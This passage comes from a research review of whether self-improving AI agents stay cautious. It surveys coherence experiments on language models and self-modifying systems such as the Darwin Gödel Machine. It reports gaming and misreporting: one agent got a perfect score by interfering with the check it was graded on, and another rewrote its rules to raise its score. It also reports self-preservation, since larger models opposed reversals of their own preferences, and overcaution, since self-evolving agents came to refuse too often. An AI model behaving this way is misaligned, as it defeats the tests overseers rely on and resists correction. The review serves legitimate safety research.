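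Even if the result holds up, it doesn't conflict with Yu and colleagues' findings, because the two papers study different kinds of pessimism. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score used to pick the final answer, so the penalty applies however many answers the search considers. Sahoo and colleagues keep the policy close to its starting point in the first stage, then maximize a plain mean, which gives no weight to disagreement among the reward models. Their first stage doesn't use several models for caution either, although DPO can. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds the minimum over an ensemble into the method.

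*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more modest reason why early caution can cause trouble later. Penalizing uncertain predictions during training on fixed data makes an agent less likely to overestimate its options, but it may also limit exploration once the agent starts learning online. The paper's method therefore trains a set of policies with different degrees of pessimism and lets the agent choose among them according to its situation, so the agent keeps its cautious policies but doesn't always follow them.

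Researchers could test whether early and late pessimism work against each other by training policies with and without a conservative first stage, then training half of each group online on the ensemble's mean score and half on a penalized score. If the conservative policies did worse only under the mean, keeping the penalty would solve the problem. If they also did worse under the penalized score, the two papers' findings would be hard to reconcile.

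### From a fixed ensemble to a redesigned one

If an agent generates many designs for its successor and scores them with its ensemble, its choice resembles best-of-n selection, and the calculation for ten judges applies to designs as it did to answers. With an error correlation of 0.6, the best-scoring of 1,000 designs could be overrated by as much as 3 standard deviations of one judge's error, and the judges might all agree on the inflated score. An agent that compared more designs would be more likely to pick one that scored well because of errors the judges share.

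However, in all these experiments, people chose the number of models, how to combine them and the strength of any penalty. The policy could exploit the ensemble but couldn't remove it. The experiments therefore test whether caution works under optimization pressure, but not whether a self-improving agent would remain cautious, which is what Omohundro's prediction concerns. Overoptimization may even give such an agent a reason to become more cautious, if it can foresee that the successor it rates highest is probably overrated.

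Redesign could also change the ensemble over several generations. Suppose each successor trained its ten judges partly on the previous generation's scores, so that the correlation of their errors rose from 0.6 to 0.9. Disagreement would fall from 0.36 to 0.09, while the largest expected overstatement would rise from 3.0 to 3.5. The agent would still have ten judges and the same decision rule, but the judges would hardly ever disagree enough to make it cautious. Afrin and Shihab note that their guarantees don't cover policies and judges that change together in this way.

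An experiment on successor design would have to let the agent edit its models, its rule for combining them and its conditions for asking for help. The agent would then have to choose among the resulting designs by its current rule. If the experimenters picked the successor by its test score, they would be measuring their own preferences. They would also need to use a standard of quality that the agent couldn't see or train on, and to measure how strongly the judges' errors were correlated in each generation. Counting the models or tracking their disagreement would not detect the kind of decline just described.

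To test whether a successor had become precise, the experimenters could offer it choices like those between the purchasing agent's suppliers. The worst-case agent prefers the old supplier's certain 40 to both the new supplier's order and the standby contract, but a precise agent that dislikes risk might do the same if the amounts were in money. The experimenters should therefore also offer a contract that pays 100 on the toss of a fair coin. The worst-case agent would value it at 50 and take it. A precise agent that turned down both delivery contracts would have to refuse it, since it offers an even chance of the same prize.

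The experiments would also need comparison groups. If agents that edited themselves at random lost their ensembles as often as agents that chose their edits, this would show that caution is easily lost, but not that agents have a reason to remove it. The experimenters could also penalize the agent for every model it runs and vary the penalty between groups. If an agent kept its ensemble when there was no penalty but dropped it when the penalty was high, it would be dropping it to save computation, and the penalty at which it switched would show how much it valued its caution.

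## Experiments on whether more capable language models choose more coherently

Observing an agent that could edit its own models and decision rule would test Omohundro's prediction directly. Researchers can already compare existing language models, though this gives less direct evidence. If capable systems tend to lose their inconsistencies, for whatever reason, stronger models should choose more coherently than weaker ones. Several studies find that stronger models have fewer preference cycles, with some exceptions. There is much less evidence on whether stronger models treat uncertainty as a precise agent would.

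### Counting cycles and fitting utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, since many models favour an option because of its position, and recorded how often the model chose each state. "Preference" here means a disposition to choose and implies nothing about feelings.

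One measure of coherence is how often a model's preferences among three outcomes form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rate fell sharply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest.

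Another measure is how well a utility function predicts the choices. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. These predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. A simple linear formula could also recover the utilities from a model's internal activations, again more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the models represent something like utilities internally, though information can be present in the activations without guiding any choices.

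Those choices were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start on the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most questions taken from Quora. In another, they chose between two professional assignments. On the Quora questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between the cycle rate and a general index of capability.

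Position bias accounts for part of this trend. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would in effect choose at random and form many cycles. Without the most biased models, the correlation on the Quora questions was −0.60 across the remaining 14 models, and a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences, was no longer statistically significant. On the professional assignments, the correlation across the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

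Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit the model. But if weak models form cycles mainly because they choose options by their position, the trend provides little evidence about models that respond to the options' content.

In a simpler setting, even small models form few cycles. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the researchers corrected for the effect of position by averaging over both orders. In 11 of the 12 models, more than 95% of the scored triples were transitive. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, reached 99.4%. The exception was Claude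 4.5 Haiku, at 85.7%.

All these results concern transitivity, which an agent can satisfy without being a precise expected-utility maximizer. For example, an agent that followed the worst-case rule perfectly would rank every option, so its preferences would never form a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices among any fixed set of options.

### Forced answers and small improvements

Forced choices can also make incomplete preferences look complete. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, and they treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. But an agent that can't rank two options may settle every such choice by habit. The purchasing agent would look perfectly decisive if it followed E-admissibility and always stayed with the old supplier when its rule permitted either. Buchanan and Foster's completeness score instead measures the probability that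 a model's answer is one of the option labels. Llama 3.1 70B's score of only 0.758 shows that it often began its answer some other way, not that it found portfolios incomparable.

Improving one option slightly is a better way to look for incompleteness. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used this method to test coherence more generally. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, forming a seven-step ladder for each. After people revised some ladders and another model checked the order of the steps, 100 ladders remained. The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each.

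A model with coherent preferences should never choose a ladder's option less often when that option moves up a step. Ajayi and colleagues counted a ladder as passing against a fixed outcome only if this held at all seven steps. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best was 80.1%. Yet the models picked the higher step about 97% of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly. A model could therefore choose A over B and an improved A over A, but choose B over the improved A. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated how coherent models are.

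The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because a model with very few cycles overall could still fail many ladders. Each comparison of a ladder with a fixed outcome contains 21 triples, made up of that outcome and two of the seven steps. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question and each triple had an independent 1% chance of being a cycle, about 19% of ladders would contain at least one cycle, which is close to the best model's failure rate. This calculation is rough, since cycles tend to cluster and neighbouring steps are harder to tell apart than randomly chosen outcomes.

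A model that never chooses a ladder's option, however good the option becomes, also passes, because the rate at which it chooses the option never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its choices showed a statistically significant trend along the ladder in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration. Its high pass rate may partly reflect choices that didn't respond to the improvements.

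Some of the failures could come from incomplete preferences. The purchasing agent that follows E-admissibility might choose the old supplier at 40 but not at 41, even though its strict preferences contain no cycle. Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest pass rates for outcomes about personal freedom and religion and the highest for outcomes about life and species. We would expect this pattern if models can't rank options when the values in their training data conflict.

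Ajayi and colleagues observe that the models nearly always chose decisively, with rates near 0 or 1 rather than 0.5. These choices could still be arbitrary, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. At that setting, even an arbitrary choice would usually come out the same way each time.

### Several rankings in one model

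Researchers often treat cycles as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven models and four tasks in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

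Suppose a model ranks the items in one fixed order, with independent noise of equal size on each. If it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this condition more than such noise could explain. They still broke it when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

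This doesn't fully refute the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.1 for the others. The utility model would then predict a choice of A over B 57% of the time, B over C almost always, and A over C only 63% of the time. These choices break the condition even though the mean utilities rank the outcomes in a single order. Only a cycle in the majority choices, with A usually chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, would contradict the utility model. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

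They suggest that a model holds several consistent rankings and answers from one of them at random. If it held the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B and was equally likely to use each, it would pick A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Votes by a company board can form cycles in the same way. Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five rankings per model, and in most cases these predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

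The number of rankings doesn't always fall as models improve. On the car dilemmas, the fit gave one ranking for Gemma 4 31B and about two for the older, smaller Gemma 3 12B. On the jokes, it gave about three for the newer model and one for the older. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

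A model like this behaves as if it used a different ranking to answer each question. It has the diversity of a credal set, but it never uses the disagreement among its rankings to decide when to hold back. It could therefore swap A for B under one ranking and then B for a worse version of A under another. Some of the diversity also comes from confusion: DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, although the city's population is a matter of fact.

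### Gambles with known probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The two are equal for an expected-utility maximizer, and the gap between them was smaller in more capable models.

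This comes closer to testing independence than counting cycles does, because the averaging formula depends on that axiom. But von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility with lotteries, whereas Mazeika and colleagues inferred it from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. These scales can differ, so an agent could maximize expected utility perfectly on the lottery scale and still show a gap on the other. The small gaps in capable models are therefore more impressive, but the remaining gaps don't prove that the models are incoherent.

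The test also can't detect a credal set, because the lotteries have known probabilities, and a worst-case agent values such lotteries as a precise agent does.

Buchanan and Foster fitted a specific utility function to their models' portfolio choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with values of β from about 0.003 to 0.011. Consider a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, and another with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation. With β at 0.003, their values are 7.0 and 4.6, so the model picks the riskier one. With β at 0.011, their values are −1.0 and 3.6, so it picks the safer one. Two models can therefore be equally coherent and make opposite choices. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion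 and report that its choices matched them closely.

The weakest results were on a condition labeled independence, which differs from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. It requires that the odds of choosing one portfolio over another stay the same when a third portfolio, worse than both, is added. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is perfect. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the third portfolio changed the odds by a factor of about 15, while 0.920 means a change of about 17%.

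Imprecision probably doesn't explain these failures. A third option can change what an agent that follows E-admissibility may choose, but only if that option is the best choice at some credences. The standby contract meets this condition, which is how it rules out the old supplier. An option that is worse than both others at every credence would change nothing. Buchanan and Foster found that the models with severe position bias did worst, which suggests that these models were reacting to how the menu looked.

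Larger models were not more coherent in every way. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, and this type of curve fitted larger models better. The researchers excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

An agent with a hyperbolic curve can change its mind as time passes. Suppose it values money due in t months at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of the full amount. Today it prefers $1,200 in 15 months, worth $480 to it, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth about $455. A year later it prefers the $1,000, because the $1,200 is still three months away and worth only about $923. Like the worst-case agent in the three-color urn game, it would need a binding plan to get what it first preferred. An exponential curve, which takes off the same percentage every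 month, never causes this reversal.

### Gambles with unknown probabilities

To find out whether a model behaves like an imprecise agent, researchers have to offer it bets whose probabilities it doesn't know. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Ellsberg's experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason before it answers. They offered it two bets with the same prize, one with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. The model showed substantial ambiguity aversion. When the probabilities were known, it almost always took the option with the higher expected value.

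An agent that followed the worst-case rule would pick the known bet, but so would a precise agent that suspected a trick. Ellsberg's argument also requires that the model pick the known bet for both colours, and how often it picks that bet overall doesn't establish this. The model may also have learned the usual human answer from texts about Ellsberg's urns.

Tak and colleagues list near-complete ambiguity aversion among the main ways reasoning models differ from people. But they studied attitudes to uncertainty in most detail in Qwen3-4B, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models. Even that model's ambiguity aversion wasn't fixed, since telling it to feel sad increased the aversion slightly, while altering its internal activations to induce sadness reduced it.

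Qwen3-4B also departs from human behaviour in a way that is easier to exploit. When asked to price the same object as a buyer and as a seller, it gave lower selling prices than buying prices on average. If it traded at those prices, someone could buy an object from it and sell it straight back at a profit. The imprecise purchasing agent avoids this loss because it charges more to sell a ticket than it would pay to buy one.

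Mazeika and colleagues also used events whose probabilities the models had to judge for themselves. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average of its utilities for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two was again smaller in more capable models, and its size had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This test could in principle reveal a worst-case agent, which would value the event at its lowest expected utility. But the researchers would have to know whether the models' valuations were too low or too high, which the size of the gap doesn't show.

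### Probabilities that should agree

A precise agent's credences must also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model assigns a 0.6 chance that a supplier is reliable, a 0.8 chance of on-time delivery if it is, and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. By the law of total probability, the chance of on-time delivery is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the model gives 0.7 when asked directly, and it trades at these odds, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if the delivery is on time. The bookmaker can then buy the same payout back from the model for $60, through bets on whether the supplier is reliable and on the delivery in each case, so the model loses $10 whatever happens.

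*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models for this kind of inconsistency. The study was prompted by the Scientist AI proposal, which relies on probabilities that agree with one another. Each model read a short set of records, such as a news source's past accuracy or an inspection log. It then answered each question in a separate session, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Potash measured the gap between the direct and the combined answer in log-odds, a scale on which 0.7 and 0.6 are 0.44 apart.

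Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, so Potash worded some questions in three ways. This separates noise from inconsistency that persists across all three wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent inconsistency | Noise from rewording | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
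| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The persistent figure gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the average gap. It was reliably above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but averaging several answers would reduce GLM's, which comes mostly from noise, and leave most of Gemini's.

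In every model, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors. An agent could therefore use its own inconsistencies to find answers it should recheck, without being told the correct answers. It would have a reason to do this even if no one was trying to exploit it. A small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the two answers can agree and both be wrong.

Every member of a credal set obeys the law of total probability, so breaking that law isn't a sign of such a set. But Potash required a single number for each answer, and an agent with a range might report different members of its set in different sessions. This could explain some of the gaps on questions that used words like "usually" instead of numbers, where a range would be reasonable. It probably isn't the main cause, because six of the seven models had average gaps of at most 0.11 on fault-diagnosis questions worded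 this way, and DeepSeek's persistent inconsistency was larger on questions that stated every probability.

### More reasoning and stronger models

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is a closer test of Omohundro's claim than comparing different models, because only the amount of deliberation changes. The table gives Ajayi and colleagues' results for the six models they tested both ways. A "clear trend" is a statistically significant trend in the model's choices along the ladder.

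| Model | Ladders passed without reasoning | Ladders passed with reasoning | Clear trend without reasoning | Clear trend with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
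| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models, most in the GPT-5.4 models. It also reduced the share of clear trends in all six, so some of the extra passes may come from choices that stopped responding to the improvements. That probably doesn't fully explain the gains in the GPT-5.4 models, because their choices also followed a smooth pattern more closely when they reasoned. Size mattered less than reasoning, and the mid-sized Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

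Tak and colleagues also found that models that reasoned first satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms more often. Their overall score pools the axioms, so a higher score could come from better transitivity with no change in independence. Qwen3-4B was averse to ambiguity even after reasoning. If deliberation pushed agents towards precision, one would expect to see it here, but one small model is weak evidence.

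Potash found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and the consistency of its probabilities. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900. Models also did not become more consistent on a question when a different wording led them to reason for longer. Potash did not test the models with reasoning switched off, so these results don't show that reasoning is useless.

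Comparisons between weaker and stronger models are only indirect evidence about self-improvement, because no model in these studies found an inconsistency in its own preferences and chose to remove it. Developers made the stronger models, using more computation, different data and different training. Some of that training relies on raters who must choose between answers they can't compare, which by itself could make a model's preferences look more complete.

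It is hard to tell how much coherence such training adds. Ajayi and colleagues tested a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, and it passed 10.1% of ladders, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. But they scored the early version by the exact probabilities it gave to each answer, which are rarely equal, so a tiny dip anywhere on the ladder counted as a failure. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the two versions scored almost the same.

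Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed, and found that larger models were more opposed to reversals of strong preferences. They stress that this doesn't show that current models resist such changes. If future agents acted on the same attitude, they would protect their goals, as Omohundro expected. They might also protect preferences that form a cycle, for the reason Bales gives.

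## Self-improving systems in use and what their selection step rewards

Some AI systems already rewrite parts of themselves. A language model proposes a change to the system's code, training data or training method, and a test determines which versions are kept or used to produce further versions. Whether the system stays cautious through these changes depends largely on what the test rewards.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

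In the 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. For most practical changes, nobody can find such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore test each change instead. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a program in which a language model reads, writes and runs code. It then repeats these steps:

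1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be picked, and having many children makes it less likely.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well enough.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. A low score doesn't exclude it, but makes it less likely to become a parent.

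After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks tested from SWE-bench, a set of problems from open-source software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language models never changed, and the gains came from better tools and procedures, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Many of these changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system hadn't used during the SWE-bench run, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the redesigned one solved 59.5%.

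When the researchers had the first agent make every modification, progress soon levelled off, so the agents' self-improvements did help them make further improvements. Progress also suffered without the archive, because one bad modification held back every later version. With the archive, a useful feature that one line of agents loses can survive in another.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent agent writes its successor, but a fixed procedure outside the agent determines which successors will have successors of their own. In the formal models of self-modification, the agent instead ranks possible successors by its own utility function. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore shows what a coding test selects for, which may differ from what an agent would choose for itself.

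### Scores that give no credit for declining

On an ordinary coding test, an agent scores zero on a task whether it declines the task or fails it. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and a 20% chance of solving each of another 30. Attempting them all would score 24 on average and declining the 30 hard ones would score 18, so the system would pick an agent that declines as a parent less often. But if the test deducted a point for each failed attempt, attempting everything would score −2 on average and declining the hard tasks would score 16, so the same selection procedure would favour the agent that declines.

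A test can also reward an agent for appearing to have a safeguard. In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and their co-authors tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing these false claims. Another got a perfect score without solving the problem, by interfering with something the check relied on, so selection by score alone would favour it. The researchers had hidden the check's code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when they didn't hide it.

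They suggest that the same loop could improve safety if its test measured safety. That seems plausible, but it would work only if agents couldn't score well by defeating the measurement.

### Agents that edit how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent rewrite this procedure too. The agents learned to track their performance across generations and to store notes on what had worked.

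One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. The median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%, although the first agent scored 0 only because it didn't answer in the required format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customized for the task reached 59%, and the difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the agents got better at making improvements. When the researchers moved the evolved procedures to a new task, grading solutions to difficult math problems, the procedures produced graders with a median accuracy of 63% within 50 iterations, while the original procedure's median was still 0.

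One of the stored notes describes a version that accepted 94% of the papers and judged only 52% correctly. In response, the agent rewrote its instructions to reject borderline papers by default, because it expected the change to raise its score. An agent might keep a cautious default for the same reason, or drop it if the test rewarded something else.

Even these agents couldn't edit the test or, in the main experiments, how the system picked parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish that self-improvement can accelerate itself or continue without limit.

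Other systems change the selection step. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve with the agents, but adopts a new evaluator only after checking it against known correct answers. Those answers guard against a drift towards evaluators that merely approve of the system's work. They would protect caution as well only if they included cases in which the correct response was to decline or ask for help.

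### Consistency between wordings

Some methods improve a model without an outside test by making its answers more consistent. Researchers call this consistency "coherence", but decision theorists use that word for something different, obeying axioms of rational choice.

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to inputs that mean the same thing, such as a question and its paraphrase. Their method replaces a model with the nearest coherent one. Suppose a model puts the chance of an on-time delivery at 0.9 for one wording of the question and 0.6 for another, and the best answer to both is 0.7. If both wordings are equally common and squared differences measure distance, the nearest coherent model answers 0.75 to both. The average squared error falls from 0.025 to 0.0025.

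Mohri and colleagues prove that the method never increases the expected distance from the ideal model if the ideal model is coherent and is among the models the method can choose. A weaker guarantee applies if the ideal model is only close to coherent. But if the two wordings meant different things and 0.9 and 0.6 were both right, averaging them to 0.75 would raise the squared error from 0 to 0.0225.

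A model can be perfectly coherent in this sense and still have cyclic preferences, if the cycle stays the same however the questions are worded. An agent that gave the range 0.3 to 0.7 for both wordings would also be coherent. The paper proves that any method with similar guarantees must have a similar structure, but this does not establish whether the improved model maximizes expected utility.

Making a model consistent could remove a reason for caution. Suppose an agent asks for help whenever its answers to two wordings of the same question differ by more than 0.2. It would ask when its answers were 0.9 and 0.6. If the method changed both to 0.75, its answers would be more accurate, but it would no longer ask.

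### Answers that predict one another

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) measures the coherence of a set of answers by its joint probability under a reference model, usually a pretrained language model. A set is coherent if each answer is easy to predict from the others.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the rest divide evenly among the four combinations of mustard and ketchup, at 17.5% each. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, both by 35% to 30%. But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, because that is the most common combination.

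The method looks for coherent answers by repeatedly picking a question and drawing a new answer to it based on the answers to all the others. Qiu and colleagues show that debate between two copies of a model, each revising its argument in response to the other's, is a case of this method. They tested the method with a 1-billion-parameter language model on sets of 100 school math problems. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and accuracy on separate problems rose from about 30% to 40%.

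In early runs, the method sometimes settled on a narrow set of answers that were consistent with each other but often wrong. The researchers reduced this problem by drawing half the new answers from the starting context. They also prove that a good reference model maximizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, but acknowledge that another method could do better in typical cases.

This definition doesn't involve utilities or require the answers to agree with one probability function for choosing bets. Coherence depends on what the reference model has learned to predict. A model trained on human writing might assign a high probability to the statement that someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red also prefers it when betting on black. Training for coherence could then strengthen ambiguity aversion instead of removing it.

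### Confidence and refusals after repeated training

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested whether a model's confidence stays calibrated when it repeatedly learns from its own answers. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answer 3,000 questions, then trained it on those answers without filtering out the wrong ones. They repeated this for five rounds and compared the results on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

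The original model was overconfident: its confidence averaged 96.3%, but its accuracy was 57.3%. The researchers therefore rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy and applied the same rescaling to the later models. The table compares several training methods. Its last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Training in each round | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds, in points | Correct answer has higher confidence |
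|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | About 0 | 71.1% |
| Two passes over each answer | +4.9 | 70.4% |
| One pass over each answer | −1.7 | 72.7% |
| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 74.2% |
| Half the answers replaced by reference answers | −19.0 | 72.0% |

Under the standard method with two passes, accuracy barely changed but the model became overconfident. On the fifth of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80%. An agent that asked for help only when its confidence was low would therefore ask less often, even though its accuracy had barely changed.

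This effect of self-training was avoidable. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, exact samples from it will, on average, contain the two answers in those proportions, so training on them doesn't systematically make the model more certain. But the standard method trained on each sampled answer twice and left out unlikely words when sampling. In the one trial without either feature, the model's uncertainty about the answers it generated stayed nearly constant. Rescaling the model's confidence after each round also undid most of the change, and this didn't require knowing the correct answers.

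This experiment shows that a detail of training can change an agent's caution without anyone intending it. The model didn't choose to become more confident. The results can't show whether a range of probabilities would survive, because they concern how well one probability matches the facts and the model never held a credal set.

Other methods can improve calibration. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) trained four small models specifically for calibration and reduced their calibration error by 56–78% without labelled answers. A drop in uncertainty can also be warranted. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), models that repeatedly revised their answers became less uncertain and better calibrated, but the revisions did not change the models themselves.

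Agents may also become less likely to refuse tasks, which is another kind of abstention. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe as they learned from experience, even when the experience was harmless. Giving them experience of refusing reduced unsafe behaviour but made them refuse too often. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that developers often add safety training late, so its effects are shallow, and that repeated feedback makes agents focus on completing tasks.

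No study appears to have tested whether an agent would keep its rule for abstaining or asking for help if it could edit that rule and choose its successor. So the existing experiments can't show whether caution disappears because agents have a reason to remove it, because agents without it score higher on a test, or because training weakens it by accident.

### Developers who choose the next model

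In experiments, the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor redesigned only the software around a fixed language model that people had chosen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave it to future work for agents to train a new underlying model as well. Even if an agent trained its own successor, people might still decide whether to use that successor.

Developers can select for caution when they decide whether to release a new model. For example, a new model might beat the old one on every coding test, while safety tests show that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorized limits. A developer who considered only capability would release the new model, but one who also considered safety could keep the old one.

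This kind of selection can preserve caution even if an agent would prefer a less cautious successor, as long as people control the selection and their tests detect the reduced caution. It has little direct effect on whether the agent has one probability function or several, because a precise agent that reliably stayed within its limits would pass such a test as easily as an imprecise one.
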